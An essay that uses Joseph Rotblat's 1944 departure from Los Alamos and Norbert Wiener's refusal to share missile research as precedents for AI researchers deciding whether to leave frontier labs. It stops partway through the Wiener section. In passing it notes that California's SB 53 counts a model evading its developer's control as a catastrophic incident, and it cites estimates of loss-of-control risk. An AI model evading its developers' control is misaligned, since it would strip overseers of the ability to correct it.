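# Scientists who withdrew from weapons research as precedents for AI researchers

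## What withdrawing from weapons research means

Some artificial intelligence researchers think the systems they are working towards could cause a catastrophe, and they have to decide whether to continue. People who discuss that decision often look to the small number of scientists who left a weapons project, declined to join one, or kept their results from the military. The two they mention most are Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who left the atomic bomb project in 1944, and Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician who in 1947 refused to send one of his wartime papers to a scientist working on guided missiles.

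*A gamble with our lives* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years training models there and at its rival OpenAI. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", and *'AI could kill us all'* (The National, 2026) reports that he urged others in the field to think twice about what they were doing. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10 per cent. Hubinger kept his job, though he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a system that surpasses human intelligence.

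So two people at the same company agreed that the danger was grave but acted in opposite ways. Coxon holds that no company can build such a system responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, AFP reported in The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Those who stay usually reply that if a careful company stops, less careful ones will lead development. More precise forecasts would not obviously settle this disagreement, and the existing ones are uncertain. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger gave a personal estimate of an unprecedented event, and that many serious researchers put the figure far lower.

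Weapons scientists are the natural comparison for AI researchers because they too knew beforehand what they might be making. The builders of most other harmful technologies discovered the harm later or expected only a modest amount. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, calls the atomic bomb perhaps the only precedent that helps us understand people who keep building something they think might destroy civilisation. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind invited the comparison themselves in 2023, when they agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should rank alongside pandemics and nuclear war (NDTV, *AI Could Kill All Humans*). Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* objects to the comparison because the US government started and oversaw the whole bomb project, whereas private companies are developing AI.

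### Capabilities work and catastrophic risk

Capabilities work is research and engineering that make AI systems able to do more, as distinct from work on making them safe. Coxon's speciality, pretraining, is a clear example, because most of what a model can do depends on this stage, in which it learns from vast amounts of data. Other jobs are harder to classify. Koehler (2023), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a review for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, judges that the vast majority of roles at these companies probably speed up AI progress, including roles outside research and engineering. The review adds that some of the jobs could do a lot to reduce the danger. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, always answers "No" to engineers considering a frontier lab, arguing that the labs' main output is research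 that brings superhuman machines closer.

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general AI systems of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. SB 53, California's 2025 law on such companies, has a more exact definition. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that the law applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, with a separate category of "large" developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

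Catastrophic risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold, counting a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the qualifying kinds of incident, including expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon and a model evading its developer's control. An accident could meet that definition and still be far smaller than the catastrophes Coxon and Hubinger have in mind.

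Their worry extends beyond two people at one company. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Those answers are four years old, and the estimate doubled when the wording changed, which is a reason not to rely on either number.

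### The Manhattan Project

Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938. Physicists elsewhere soon saw that it might be used to make a bomb, and that Germany had a head start. In August 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wrote a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning President Roosevelt of "extremely powerful" bombs, as the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* recounts. In 1940 two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote in a memorandum quoted by Tallarita that the weapon might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill many civilians. But they argued that Germany could be developing it, that no shelter would protect people against it, and that the best answer to a German bomb would be the threat of another.

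Many scientists agreed to work on the bomb because they believed Germany might build one first and wanted to have it as a deterrent. That belief about Germany was their condition for taking part.

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project, its atomic bomb programme, in June 1942. The project employed more than 130,000 people. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, produced the uranium and plutonium, while scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs. Very few of the workers knew what their work was for, so most never had to decide whether to help build an atomic bomb. Those who could have refused to work on a bomb were a much smaller group, mostly scientists.

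The order of events in 1945 matters to almost every later argument about them, because the bomb was tested and used after the danger that had drawn many of the scientists in was gone. Germany surrendered on 7 May, according to a National Park Service chronology (the surrender took effect on the 8th, the date many histories give). The first test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. American forces dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August, thirteen weeks after the German surrender, and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. The two bombings had killed more than 200,000 people by the end of the year.

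The people in charge had never adopted the scientists' condition. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, by the mathematician Lamperti (2012), retells a story from Samuel Goudsmit, scientific leader of ALSOS, the American mission that searched for the German bomb programme and found that Germany had no bomb. Early in 1945 Goudsmit remarked to an army major that the United States would not need to use its own bomb now. The major replied that if they had such a weapon, they were going to use it.

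### Leaving, declining and withholding

Withdrawal means leaving a project after working on it, at least partly for reasons of conscience, as Rotblat did when he left Los Alamos. Refusal to join means declining such work before starting it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist who had helped to explain fission, answered an invitation to Los Alamos with "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Withholding means keeping one's results from people who would use them in ways one opposes, and the standard example is Wiener's refusal to supply his paper.

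Withdrawing, refusing to join and withholding a result differ in practice. Someone who withdraws knows the project from the inside but has already contributed to it and cannot undo that. Before Rotblat went to Los Alamos, he worked on experiments in Liverpool that helped show a bomb was feasible, according to the US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*. Someone who refuses to join has contributed nothing, but usually has to decide with much less information. A scientist who withholds a result may keep working in the same field and control only who gets the result. All three have to answer the replaceability argument, the claim that their choice changes little because someone else will do the same work.

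Motives can be hard to classify. Isidor Rabi, a physicist working on radar at MIT, turned down Oppenheimer's offer to make him associate director at Los Alamos. Lamperti thinks his main reason was probably that he wanted to beat Germany and believed radar would do more towards it. His wife also did not want to move, and he had hated bombing since seeing pictures of a Japanese raid on Shanghai in 1933. Rabi later did some consulting at Los Alamos, and he accepted the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as helping to end the war quickly. Because motives can be this mixed, we can ask little more than that a scientist refused "at least in part" for reasons of conscience, and in Rabi's case that part was small.

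A scientist's withdrawal can influence colleagues only if they hear about it. Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division at Los Alamos, organised discussions there about what the bomb would do to civilisation, then let Oppenheimer persuade him to carry on. Twenty-five years after the Trinity test, he wrote that one might have expected at least one of the hundreds of scientists to leave when Germany fell, and that he regretted not having done so himself. He did not know that Rotblat had already left, about five months before the surrender. Security officers had made Rotblat promise to keep his reason secret. We can't conclude that Wilson would have followed Rotblat had he known, since he was describing his state of mind decades later and said that stopping had simply not occurred to him.

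Wiener, by contrast, made his refusal public in the *Atlantic Monthly*. In *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), he explains that he wanted other scientists to know of it so that they could make their own decisions. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Researchers can also speak out without leaving, as Hubinger and his colleague Samuel Marks did at Anthropic. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

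### Five questions for each case

Cases this different are easy to blur together into one story about brave scientists. Asking the same things of each of them helps.

1. What was the person asked to do? Designing a bomb is a different request from posting a copy of an old paper. In an AI company, a pretraining researcher who leaves is giving up capabilities work, and a safety researcher who leaves may be giving up the job of restraining it.

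2. What reason did they give, and when did they give it? Some people object to the weapon itself. Others accept it on a condition, and stop when the condition fails. The reason on record at the time can also be false: Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland, and his own full account, Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, dates from some 40 years afterwards.

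3. What did it cost them? Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. A cost of that kind is decent evidence that someone means what they say. It has no bearing on whether they are right.

4. What happened to the project?

5. What did they do next? Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped to found Pugwash, the conferences of scientists on nuclear weapons and world affairs, held since 1957. Much of what people admire in him belongs to this later period.

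### Possible, right, effective

Someone who cites Rotblat to an AI researcher may be claiming that leaving is possible, that it is right, or that it works, and each claim needs its own evidence.

The easiest thing for a precedent to establish is that withdrawal is possible. One well-documented case is enough, provided that the circumstances are close. Employees of AI companies can resign without an army's permission, so they don't need a case from 1944 to show that they can leave. An old case might still show that a person can leave when hardly anyone around them is considering it, which is harder than it sounds. One contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* has the impression that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to come to think that alignment will be fairly easy, in good part because of motivated reasoning and the influence of the group. This is one person's impression,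 but it resembles Wilson's recollection that at Los Alamos the idea of stopping "was not in the air".

Showing that an act was right requires a moral argument and an account of what the person could have known at the time. The outcome is a poor substitute. Lamperti thinks there is a strong case, with hindsight, that the Allies would have done better never to build the bomb, but he cannot see how anyone could have justified that choice in 1940 or 1941. By the end of 1944 the evidence about Germany had changed, and the same person could reasonably have reached a different answer. Anyone who uses the case as moral support for leaving an AI company therefore has to say on what condition the researcher agreed to do the work, and what has happened to that condition since.

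Effectiveness is the most demanding, because it depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, which was ready the following summer. The dates alone cannot show whether it delayed the project even by a day. His admirers more often point to Pugwash, which Lamperti believes surely contributed to arms control. Even if it did, it would not follow that leaving Los Alamos made this possible, because Rotblat himself mentions meeting former Manhattan Project colleagues at the conferences who shared his concern about the weapons they had helped to make.

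Some cases may also have been forgotten. The Department of Energy and Lamperti both call Rotblat the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on moral grounds. They may well be right, but Wilson was just as sure that nobody had left on those grounds. People who left quietly, gave a family reason and never became famous would be very hard to find now, so the evidence also doesn't show whether their leaving had any effect.

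## Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos, 1944

Joseph Rotblat nearly became one of those forgotten cases. He sailed home from the United States on Christmas Eve 1944, leaving his colleagues to think he was worried about his wife, and did not explain himself in print until August 1985, when he was 76. Rotblat (1985) began *Leaving the bomb project*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, by saying that he had left out "all extraneous personal elements", and that this did not make them unimportant. Nearly everything people now say about his departure comes from that article or from interviews he gave afterwards. Historians have since restored some of the personal elements, which has made the story more complicated.

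### Why he started work on a bomb

Early in 1939, in Warsaw, Rotblat found that uranium atoms give off neutrons when they split. Those neutrons can split more atoms, and he saw that this would cause an explosion if it happened fast enough. *The man who disowned his brainchild* (Wilkie and Connor, 1995) quotes him as writing, "My first reflex was to put the whole thing out of my mind." He compared himself to someone ignoring the first symptoms of a fatal disease. He was afraid then that somebody else would build the bomb, and it had not occurred to him that he might.

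In April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron and was building a cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. Rotblat was still afraid. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that a German scientific article had added to his fear by mentioning military applications at the end. He also said he needed months to find a justification for working on a bomb.

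Rotblat justified working on the atomic bomb as deterrence. He reasoned that Germany might use one, and that Britain could prevent this only by having its own and threatening to retaliate. *Leaving Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) quotes Rotblat as saying he never envisaged the Allies using the weapon, "not even against the Germans".

He still hesitated. In August 1939 he went back to Warsaw to fetch his wife, Tola, and showed his calculations to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found nothing wrong with them. Wertenstein would not tell Rotblat what to do, but said he would not work on such a thing himself. Tola was recovering from appendicitis and her doctors thought her unfit to travel, so Rotblat returned alone. His biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that he took the last train the Germans let through Berlin before they invaded. Poland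 fell within weeks. Rotblat concluded that nothing else would stop Germany, and in November he asked Chadwick to let him start, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*.

As far as Rotblat knew, nobody else in Britain was working on an atomic bomb. Frisch and Peierls soon started in Birmingham, but Chadwick, who said very little, did not tell him about other people's work. Rotblat therefore thought he had begun the British bomb effort, and in the 1989 interview he gave this as one reason he later felt more responsible than colleagues who had been recruited.

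By 1985 Rotblat no longer believed the deterrence argument. He thought a threat of retaliation would not have worked on Hitler, whose last order from the Berlin bunker would very likely have been to destroy London, whatever the consequences for Germany. So he concluded that his reason for joining had been a bad one even while the German danger seemed real.

### Groves, Bohr and the news about Germany

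Britain and the United States agreed at Quebec in 1943 to pool their work on the bomb, and only British subjects could join the British team. Frisch, Peierls and Klaus Fuchs took British citizenship overnight. Rotblat refused because he meant to go home after the war and help rebuild Polish science. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, made an exception for him after Chadwick intervened.

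At Los Alamos, Rotblat used the cyclotron to study the gamma rays that accompany fission. He lived at first with the Chadwicks, and Groves sometimes came to dinner. One evening in March 1944, as Rotblat tells it, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was of course to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat claimed to remember the meaning of the remark but not its exact words. He had no illusions about Stalin, whose pact with Hitler had opened the way for the invasion of Poland. But thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the fighting that tied down the German army, and he felt the project was a betrayal of them. He told Sherwin he was too stunned to answer, and that Chadwick said nothing either.

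He also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news on Rotblat's radio. Bohr sometimes stayed afterward and described the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat had not thought about the post-war world in this way before.

Meanwhile, the size of the American effort was persuading Rotblat that Germany could not match it in the middle of a war. He later told Sherwin that Chadwick visited from Washington in October 1944 and said that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans were not working on a bomb. A few days after the visit, Rotblat said he wanted to leave.

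Chadwick did not share Rotblat's politics and was unhappy about the trouble this would cause with the Americans, but he took the request to Captain Peer de Silva, the laboratory's head of intelligence. De Silva showed him a thick file with allegations that Rotblat planned to return to England, parachute into Soviet-held Poland, and hand over the secrets of the bomb. Agents had been following Rotblat for months and had reported on his meetings with a woman in Santa Fe, whom the museum's *Spotlight* names as Elspeth Bobbs. Rotblat said he was helping someone in distress. Chadwick had approved the visits, although they broke a security rule. The agents had invented conversations with dates and places, and Rotblat could show that he had been elsewhere.

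De Silva conceded that the file was worthless, but he would not let Rotblat tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat later wrote in an email to a contributor to The New York Review of Books that security officials had threatened him with arrest if he did. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about Tola. His colleagues threw him a farewell party. Before leaving Los Alamos, he packed his research notes and letters into a box. Chadwick helped him put it on the train from Washington to New York, but when Rotblat arrived in New York, the box was gone. He wrote that he never got it back.

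### The argument for leaving

Rotblat's reasoning is short enough to set out in steps:

1. Helping to make an atomic bomb is acceptable only as a way to deter Germany from using one.
2. Nobody needs to deter Germany from using a bomb that it will not have.
3. Germany will not have one.
4. So helping is no longer acceptable, and he should stop.

The argument depends on the word "only" in its first step. Rotblat was emphatic in 1989 that fear of a German bomb had been his sole reason for taking part. A colleague who joined out of the same fear, but later came to think the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, could agree that Germany was out of the race and keep working without contradicting himself. The argument requires a person to leave only if no second reason has replaced the first. A second reason is easy to find once one has a laboratory, a team and an unfinished problem, so it is worth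 writing down the first one before starting.

This argument doesn't depend on Groves's remark or Bohr's forecast. Those support a different argument, that the people in charge wanted the bomb for a purpose Rotblat opposed. Newspapers have tended to merge the two arguments. Wilkie and Connor report that Rotblat heard Groves's remark and decided to quit. But in his emails to the New York Review of Books contributor, Rotblat said that the remark shocked him and that he left because of the news about Germany.

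He also did not think scientists should always refuse to work on weapons. "Not being an absolute pacifist", he wrote at the end of the 1985 article, he could not guarantee that he would behave differently if a similar situation arose. The Pugwash History Project's *Rotblat* (2009) notes that this admission often surprises people and attributes it to his scientific precision. It also follows from his argument, since leaving because a condition has failed does not commit him to refusing when the condition holds.

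### Why his colleagues stayed

Fear of a German bomb had been the main motive for many others at Los Alamos, so Rotblat wanted to know why they did not leave too. He could not discuss his decision with them after he announced it, so he relied on earlier conversations and much later ones. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, after years spent on calculations. These scientists thought that any debate about using it should wait until after the test. Others put the debate off until the end of the war because they believed a bomb would save American lives by ending the fighting with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but kept quiet to protect their careers.

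Rotblat considered these scientists the minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. This is a harsh judgement on several thousand people whom he had no way of surveying. But CERN Courier also reports that few people at the laboratory asked whether they should continue, even though Germany was close to defeat and physicists knew that Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

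Rotblat blamed the war for part of this. He had come across a May 1943 letter from Oppenheimer to the physicist Enrico Fermi about a plan to poison food with radioactive strontium. Oppenheimer thought they should not attempt it unless they could kill half a million people. Rotblat was sure that the same men would have found the idea barbaric in peacetime, and he did not claim to be immune to such a change himself.

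Rotblat's position differed from that of most physicists at Los Alamos in ways that had little to do with conscience. Chadwick saw high-level intelligence and passed some of it on to him. Chadwick had earlier asked him to work out whether Germany could shell London with radioactive material, and Rotblat had found that it could not make enough. Most physicists at Los Alamos got no such briefings. Groves tried to restrict news about Germany so that the scientists would keep working, according to a comment by his biographer Stan Norris on *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, a blog post by Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy. A physicist who still believed in December 1944 that Germany was building a bomb did not have Rotblat's reason to leave. Rotblat also answered to Chadwick, not Oppenheimer, and had a university department in another country to go back to.

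### How well the account holds up

Brown, who used Rotblat's papers to write his biography, says in his 2025 article that the circumstances of the departure were "far more complicated than the moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble". Some of the complications concern timing or other people's motives, and a few details in the story may be wrong.

#### From March to December

Norris asked in his comment why Rotblat stayed for most of the year if Groves's remark was so shocking. Groves's appointment book places him at Los Alamos on 1–3 March and 25–29 March 1944, and Norris thinks the dinner probably took place during the second visit. Rotblat left about eight months after that. Even if he asked to go in October, as he remembered, he had waited at least six months.

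In a 1998 interview that another commenter quoted in reply, Rotblat explained why he had stayed. He said he had seen soon after arriving that a German bomb was unlikely, but he could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, so he kept working, unhappily. This is reasonable given his motive. If he wanted to avoid being defenceless against Hitler, a small chance of a German bomb may have been enough to justify going on, and a general's remark about Russia did not reduce that chance. The delay is hard to explain only if the remark was what made him leave. Norris similarly concluded that the news about Germany was the more likely reason.

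The date of that news is less certain. Sherwin was surprised that Rotblat placed it in October, because the Alsos mission had not yet found its evidence, but Rotblat insisted when asked if he was sure. Norris says that Groves was not convinced until the end of November or the beginning of December. However, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1994) claims that British atomic scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb, so Chadwick could well have had news to pass on by October 1944.

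If the Federation is right, the condition on which Rotblat agreed to go to Los Alamos had already failed when he set out, though he could not have known it. The Federation adds that the British made no great effort to alert the American scientists, and that what they did say persuaded no one. Someone who works on a project under such a condition usually depends on the people running it to tell him whether the condition still holds, and they may have reasons not to.

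#### Whether Chadwick pushed him out

Brown has also argued that Rotblat did not simply leave. The fullest easily available account of this argument is second-hand, from Wellerstein, who heard Brown speak in June 2012 and had not yet read his book. In this version, the trouble began with French scientists whom Groves had reluctantly allowed into the project, in Canada, at British insistence. Once the Allies had driven the Germans out of France, these scientists wanted to go home and see their old chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. Groves did not want them to spread knowledge of the bomb around the world, and a row broke out between the British and American governments. It was then in Chadwick's interest to calm things down by removing everyone who was not British from his team, which would have included Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen.

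Wellerstein added a correction to his post saying that the French dispute surfaced in December 1944. If Rotblat asked to leave in October, the dispute can't have prompted his request, and it explains only why Chadwick, who had objected at first, was willing to let him go by Christmas. If he asked in late November or December, the two causes overlap and we can't separate them.

The October date rests on what Rotblat remembered at the age of 80, and his memory for dates was not perfect. He told Sherwin that he reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but according to Norris, Groves's appointment book shows Rotblat in the general's Washington office on 25 February, apparently on his way there. That slip of a month or two is a reason to treat the October date as approximate, though it doesn't prove that he also misdated what happened in the autumn, which he said he could not forget because it made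 up his mind.

Chadwick also had a motive unrelated to the French. Brown's 2025 article quotes a letter in which he told Rotblat that his return had "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics, since nobody then in England knew more about cyclotrons. This doesn't conflict with Rotblat's having asked to leave for reasons of conscience, because Chadwick could have welcomed the request for his own reasons.

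#### His family

Rotblat admitted to Sherwin that the cover story was partly true. Tola had last written in December 1939. Five years later he did not know whether she or anyone else in his family was alive, and he had practical reasons to want to be nearer to Poland. In 1945 he learned that six of his relatives had survived and that the Nazis had murdered Tola at the Belzec extermination camp. These are surely among the personal elements he chose to leave out of the article.

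So Rotblat had at least two reasons to go home, and the one he gave publicly was sincere but incomplete. Nobody can say how much conscience influenced his decision, perhaps not even Rotblat, who wrote in the same opening passage that countless small events shape what we do.

#### The dinner and the box

The American historian Barton Bernstein has doubted whether Rotblat remembered Groves's remark accurately. Rotblat's own accounts vary slightly. In 1985 he wrote that Groves had called subduing the Soviets "the real purpose", but to Sherwin he described it as one purpose among others, which would be a much less startling remark from a general.

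Groves certainly held such views. At the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, he testified that from about two weeks after taking charge of the project, he had regarded Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. His testimony makes the remark believable, but it isn't evidence that he said it at the Chadwicks' table. Brown told the 2012 meeting that he found the story not implausible. Wellerstein half agrees, but thinks there is something "too perfect" about it. Brown has also suggested that Groves might have been testing the loyalty of the one Polish citizen on the team. Bernstein replied that he couldn't dismiss the idea but wasn't ready to embrace it.

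The story of the lost box has held up less well. In *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), Martin Underwood reports that papers in Rotblat's archive are inconsistent with some aspects of the account. The Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge now holds a large number of Rotblat's personal papers from Los Alamos, and Underwood could not reconcile this with the claim that a box containing all his documents had disappeared on a train. Perhaps some of the papers travelled separately, or the box turned up and Rotblat forgot. Retellings often emphasize the episode and include the suspicion that de Silva took the box to keep it out of Soviet hands.

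Rotblat's argument doesn't depend on the box, and only his supporting argument about the project's purpose depends on the dinner. The errors still matter because the main evidence for why he left is his own account from some forty years later, and he got at least some things wrong. The basic sequence is secure, though. He left months before Germany surrendered, while the bomb was unfinished and nearly everyone around him was staying.

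### The only scientist to leave

Several writers say Rotblat was the only scientist to leave, but they word the claim differently. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the American-British project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to develop a bomb. Marnham, in *Shadow of the Bomb*, says he was the only one who left Los Alamos when he discovered that the danger had passed. The Pugwash History Project drops the qualification about Germany and extends the claim to the whole Manhattan Project. The New York Review of Books sensibly adds "as far as I know".

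Holdren's and Marnham's versions are preferable because they are about withdrawal. They therefore exclude physicists such as Max Born and Lise Meitner, who refused to work on the bomb at all, and people who objected but stayed. Rotblat left while Germany was still fighting, on the basis of an intelligence report. Some retellings get this timing wrong. The common story, as Wellerstein summarizes it, has him leaving after the war in Europe had ended, which would make his decision look easier than it was.

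The evidence supports little more than the claim that Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on moral grounds. Los Alamos was one of several Manhattan Project sites, and nobody seems to have checked why everyone who resigned from the others did so. Even at Los Alamos, people's motives are poorly recorded, and Rotblat himself left under a cover story.

### What his leaving changed

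Nobody has shown that Rotblat's departure affected the bomb's schedule, and there is little reason to think it did. He was measuring gamma rays, and by his own account the hard problem in 1944 was implosion, which meant setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing it evenly with shaped explosives. He said this was not his field at all. His earlier experiments at Liverpool had probably contributed more to the bomb than his work at Los Alamos.

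Rotblat might have influenced his colleagues if he had not been ordered to keep quiet. Brown places him in the cyclotron group under Robert Wilson, who later believed that nobody had walked out. Wilson almost certainly noticed that a member of his own group had gone home, but he did not know why.

The order doesn't explain why Rotblat stayed silent for forty years. He said in the 1989 interview that he felt free to talk about these matters once he was back in Britain, but did not want to discuss that part of his life in public. He wrote the article because the editors of the Bulletin asked him to, and because John Holdren, who was on its board, agreed to do something Rotblat wanted on the condition that he write it. His departure became an example to other scientists only when the article appeared in 1985, four decades into the arms race that Bohr had described.

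Rotblat suffered for leaving. He faced an accusation of spying, and, according to Wilkie and Connor, the authorities forbade him to contact his former colleagues and the United States kept him out until 1964.

### Liverpool, medicine and Pugwash

After leaving Los Alamos, Rotblat went back to nuclear physics for about five years, though people sometimes tell the story as if he went straight into the peace movement. Chadwick wanted him to revive the depleted department at Liverpool and to collate the nuclear physics data that British scientists were bringing home from the Manhattan Project. Rotblat revived the department so well that Chadwick praised him to Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron. Rotblat then won a very large government grant for a more powerful accelerator and chose to put it in the crypt of an unbuilt cathedral.

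According to Wellerstein's report of Brown's talk, Rotblat also went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British atomic programme. His actual argument was about one project and one enemy, and it did not require him to give up nuclear physics. The teaching is easier to reconcile with that argument than with the idea that he had finished with the bomb.

Rotblat's wider change of mind came after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, eight months after he had left Los Alamos. He knew from his time there that a hydrogen bomb might be possible, and when he heard about Hiroshima he thought of what Bohr had told him. Brown says that in response he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to leave academic nuclear physics for medical work that would benefit people directly. He began campaigning fairly soon, helping to set up the Atomic Scientists Association in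 Britain and its Atom Train, a travelling exhibition on the good and bad uses of nuclear energy.

The second took longer. In 1949 he applied for the chair of physics at the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, and he moved there in 1950. Chadwick tried hard to keep him. Rotblat told Brown in 1994 that Chadwick's last attempt was to warn him that he was close to election to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, but would never be elected if he went to a hospital. The Society did not elect him until 1995, when he was 86. If Rotblat's memory of the conversation is right, the move to medicine did more lasting damage to his scientific standing than leaving the Manhattan Project.

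His new field also equipped him to tell the public something about weapons that governments had not. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust. After meeting a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust, Rotblat worked out from its composition that most of the bomb's energy must have come from fission, which meant far more fallout than the public had heard about. He published his conclusion despite official opposition. By then he had met the philosopher Bertrand Russell through a BBC television programme on the bomb, and in 1955 he signed the manifesto in which Russell and Albert Einstein warned that nuclear war might end the human race.

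The manifesto led to the first Pugwash conference, held in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, with money from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. Rotblat was secretary-general of the conferences until 1973 and became president in 1988. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War attended, and some had influence with their governments. *The launch of Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (British Pugwash, 2012) reports that the director of the Pugwash History Project called this "Track-2 diplomacy", meaning unofficial meetings between influential people when official talks are stuck. In the 1950s critics called the participants dupes of Soviet propaganda. British officials were suspicious too, but by the early 1960s they considered the conferences respectable.

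Supporters most often credit Pugwash with helping to bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Wilkie and Connor attribute this to a Pugwash conference where Soviet and American scientists jointly proposed using seismic instruments to check for cheating. The instruments would have helped with underground tests, which are the hard ones to detect, but the 1963 treaty left those legal. The proposal is therefore more relevant to the complete ban that the negotiators failed to reach than to the partial one they signed. Rotblat's work on fallout is more directly linked to the treaty, because public alarm about fallout was one of the pressures for ending tests in the atmosphere.

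Some of the other claims are weaker. Wilkie and Connor report an unattributed suggestion that Pugwash scientists carried the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis to Moscow. Paul Rogers, a professor of peace studies, said at the 2012 event that Pugwash had influenced people around the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. That event was the launch of an admiring biography, and British Pugwash had organised it. Times Higher Education's review of the same book, *Keeper of the Nuclear Conscience* (2012), is less admiring. It calls Pugwash well intentioned but "sometimes poorly led", though it still describes Rotblat as one of the few scientists who changed what governments did about nuclear disarmament.

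Rotblat and Pugwash each received half of the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The committee cited their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear arms in international affairs, work they did in the forty years after the manifesto. Rotblat said the award was not for him but for the small group of scientists who had done that work.

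## Norbert Wiener refuses to share missile research, 1947

Norbert Wiener, then a 52-year-old professor at MIT, published his reasons at once, unlike Rotblat, who kept his private for forty years. Wiener's letter refusing a missile researcher's request appeared in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947. The same month, he pulled out of a computing conference sponsored by the US Navy.

Wiener did not think his refusal would keep the paper from anyone, and he told the researcher where else to ask for it. Later in 1947 he wrote that trying to suppress the new techniques of computing and automatic control would only do harm, which seems at first to contradict his refusal.

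### Predicting where an aircraft will be

Wiener had been eager to help in the war. In September 1940 he wrote to Vannevar Bush, who was organising American military research, suggesting ways to speed up the design of aircraft wings and shells. Galison (1994), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, reports that Wiener also repeated an earlier proposal to fill a large volume of sky with inflammable gas from containers that would burst in the air.

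He ended up working on anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be, knowing only where it has been. Wiener (1956), in *I Am a Mathematician*, the second volume of his autobiography, compared this to shooting at a flying duck. He and a young engineer, Julian Bigelow, built devices to predict the aircraft's position. The devices that best followed smooth curves swung violently when the path turned sharply. Wiener came to think that no design could avoid this, so he looked for the best compromise.

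Suppose x(t) is the aircraft's position at time t, and p(t) is the prediction, made at time t, of where it will be h seconds later. The error is x(t + h) − p(t). Wiener chose the predictor that minimized the average of [x(t + h) − p(t)]² over the whole run, using only positions up to time t. The best predictor depends on how aircraft usually move, so the problem was statistical. It led to an integral equation, in which the unknown function appears inside an integral. Wiener had already studied a very similar equation with the mathematician Eberhard Hopf. Wiener and Bigelow could build the solution from ordinary electrical parts.

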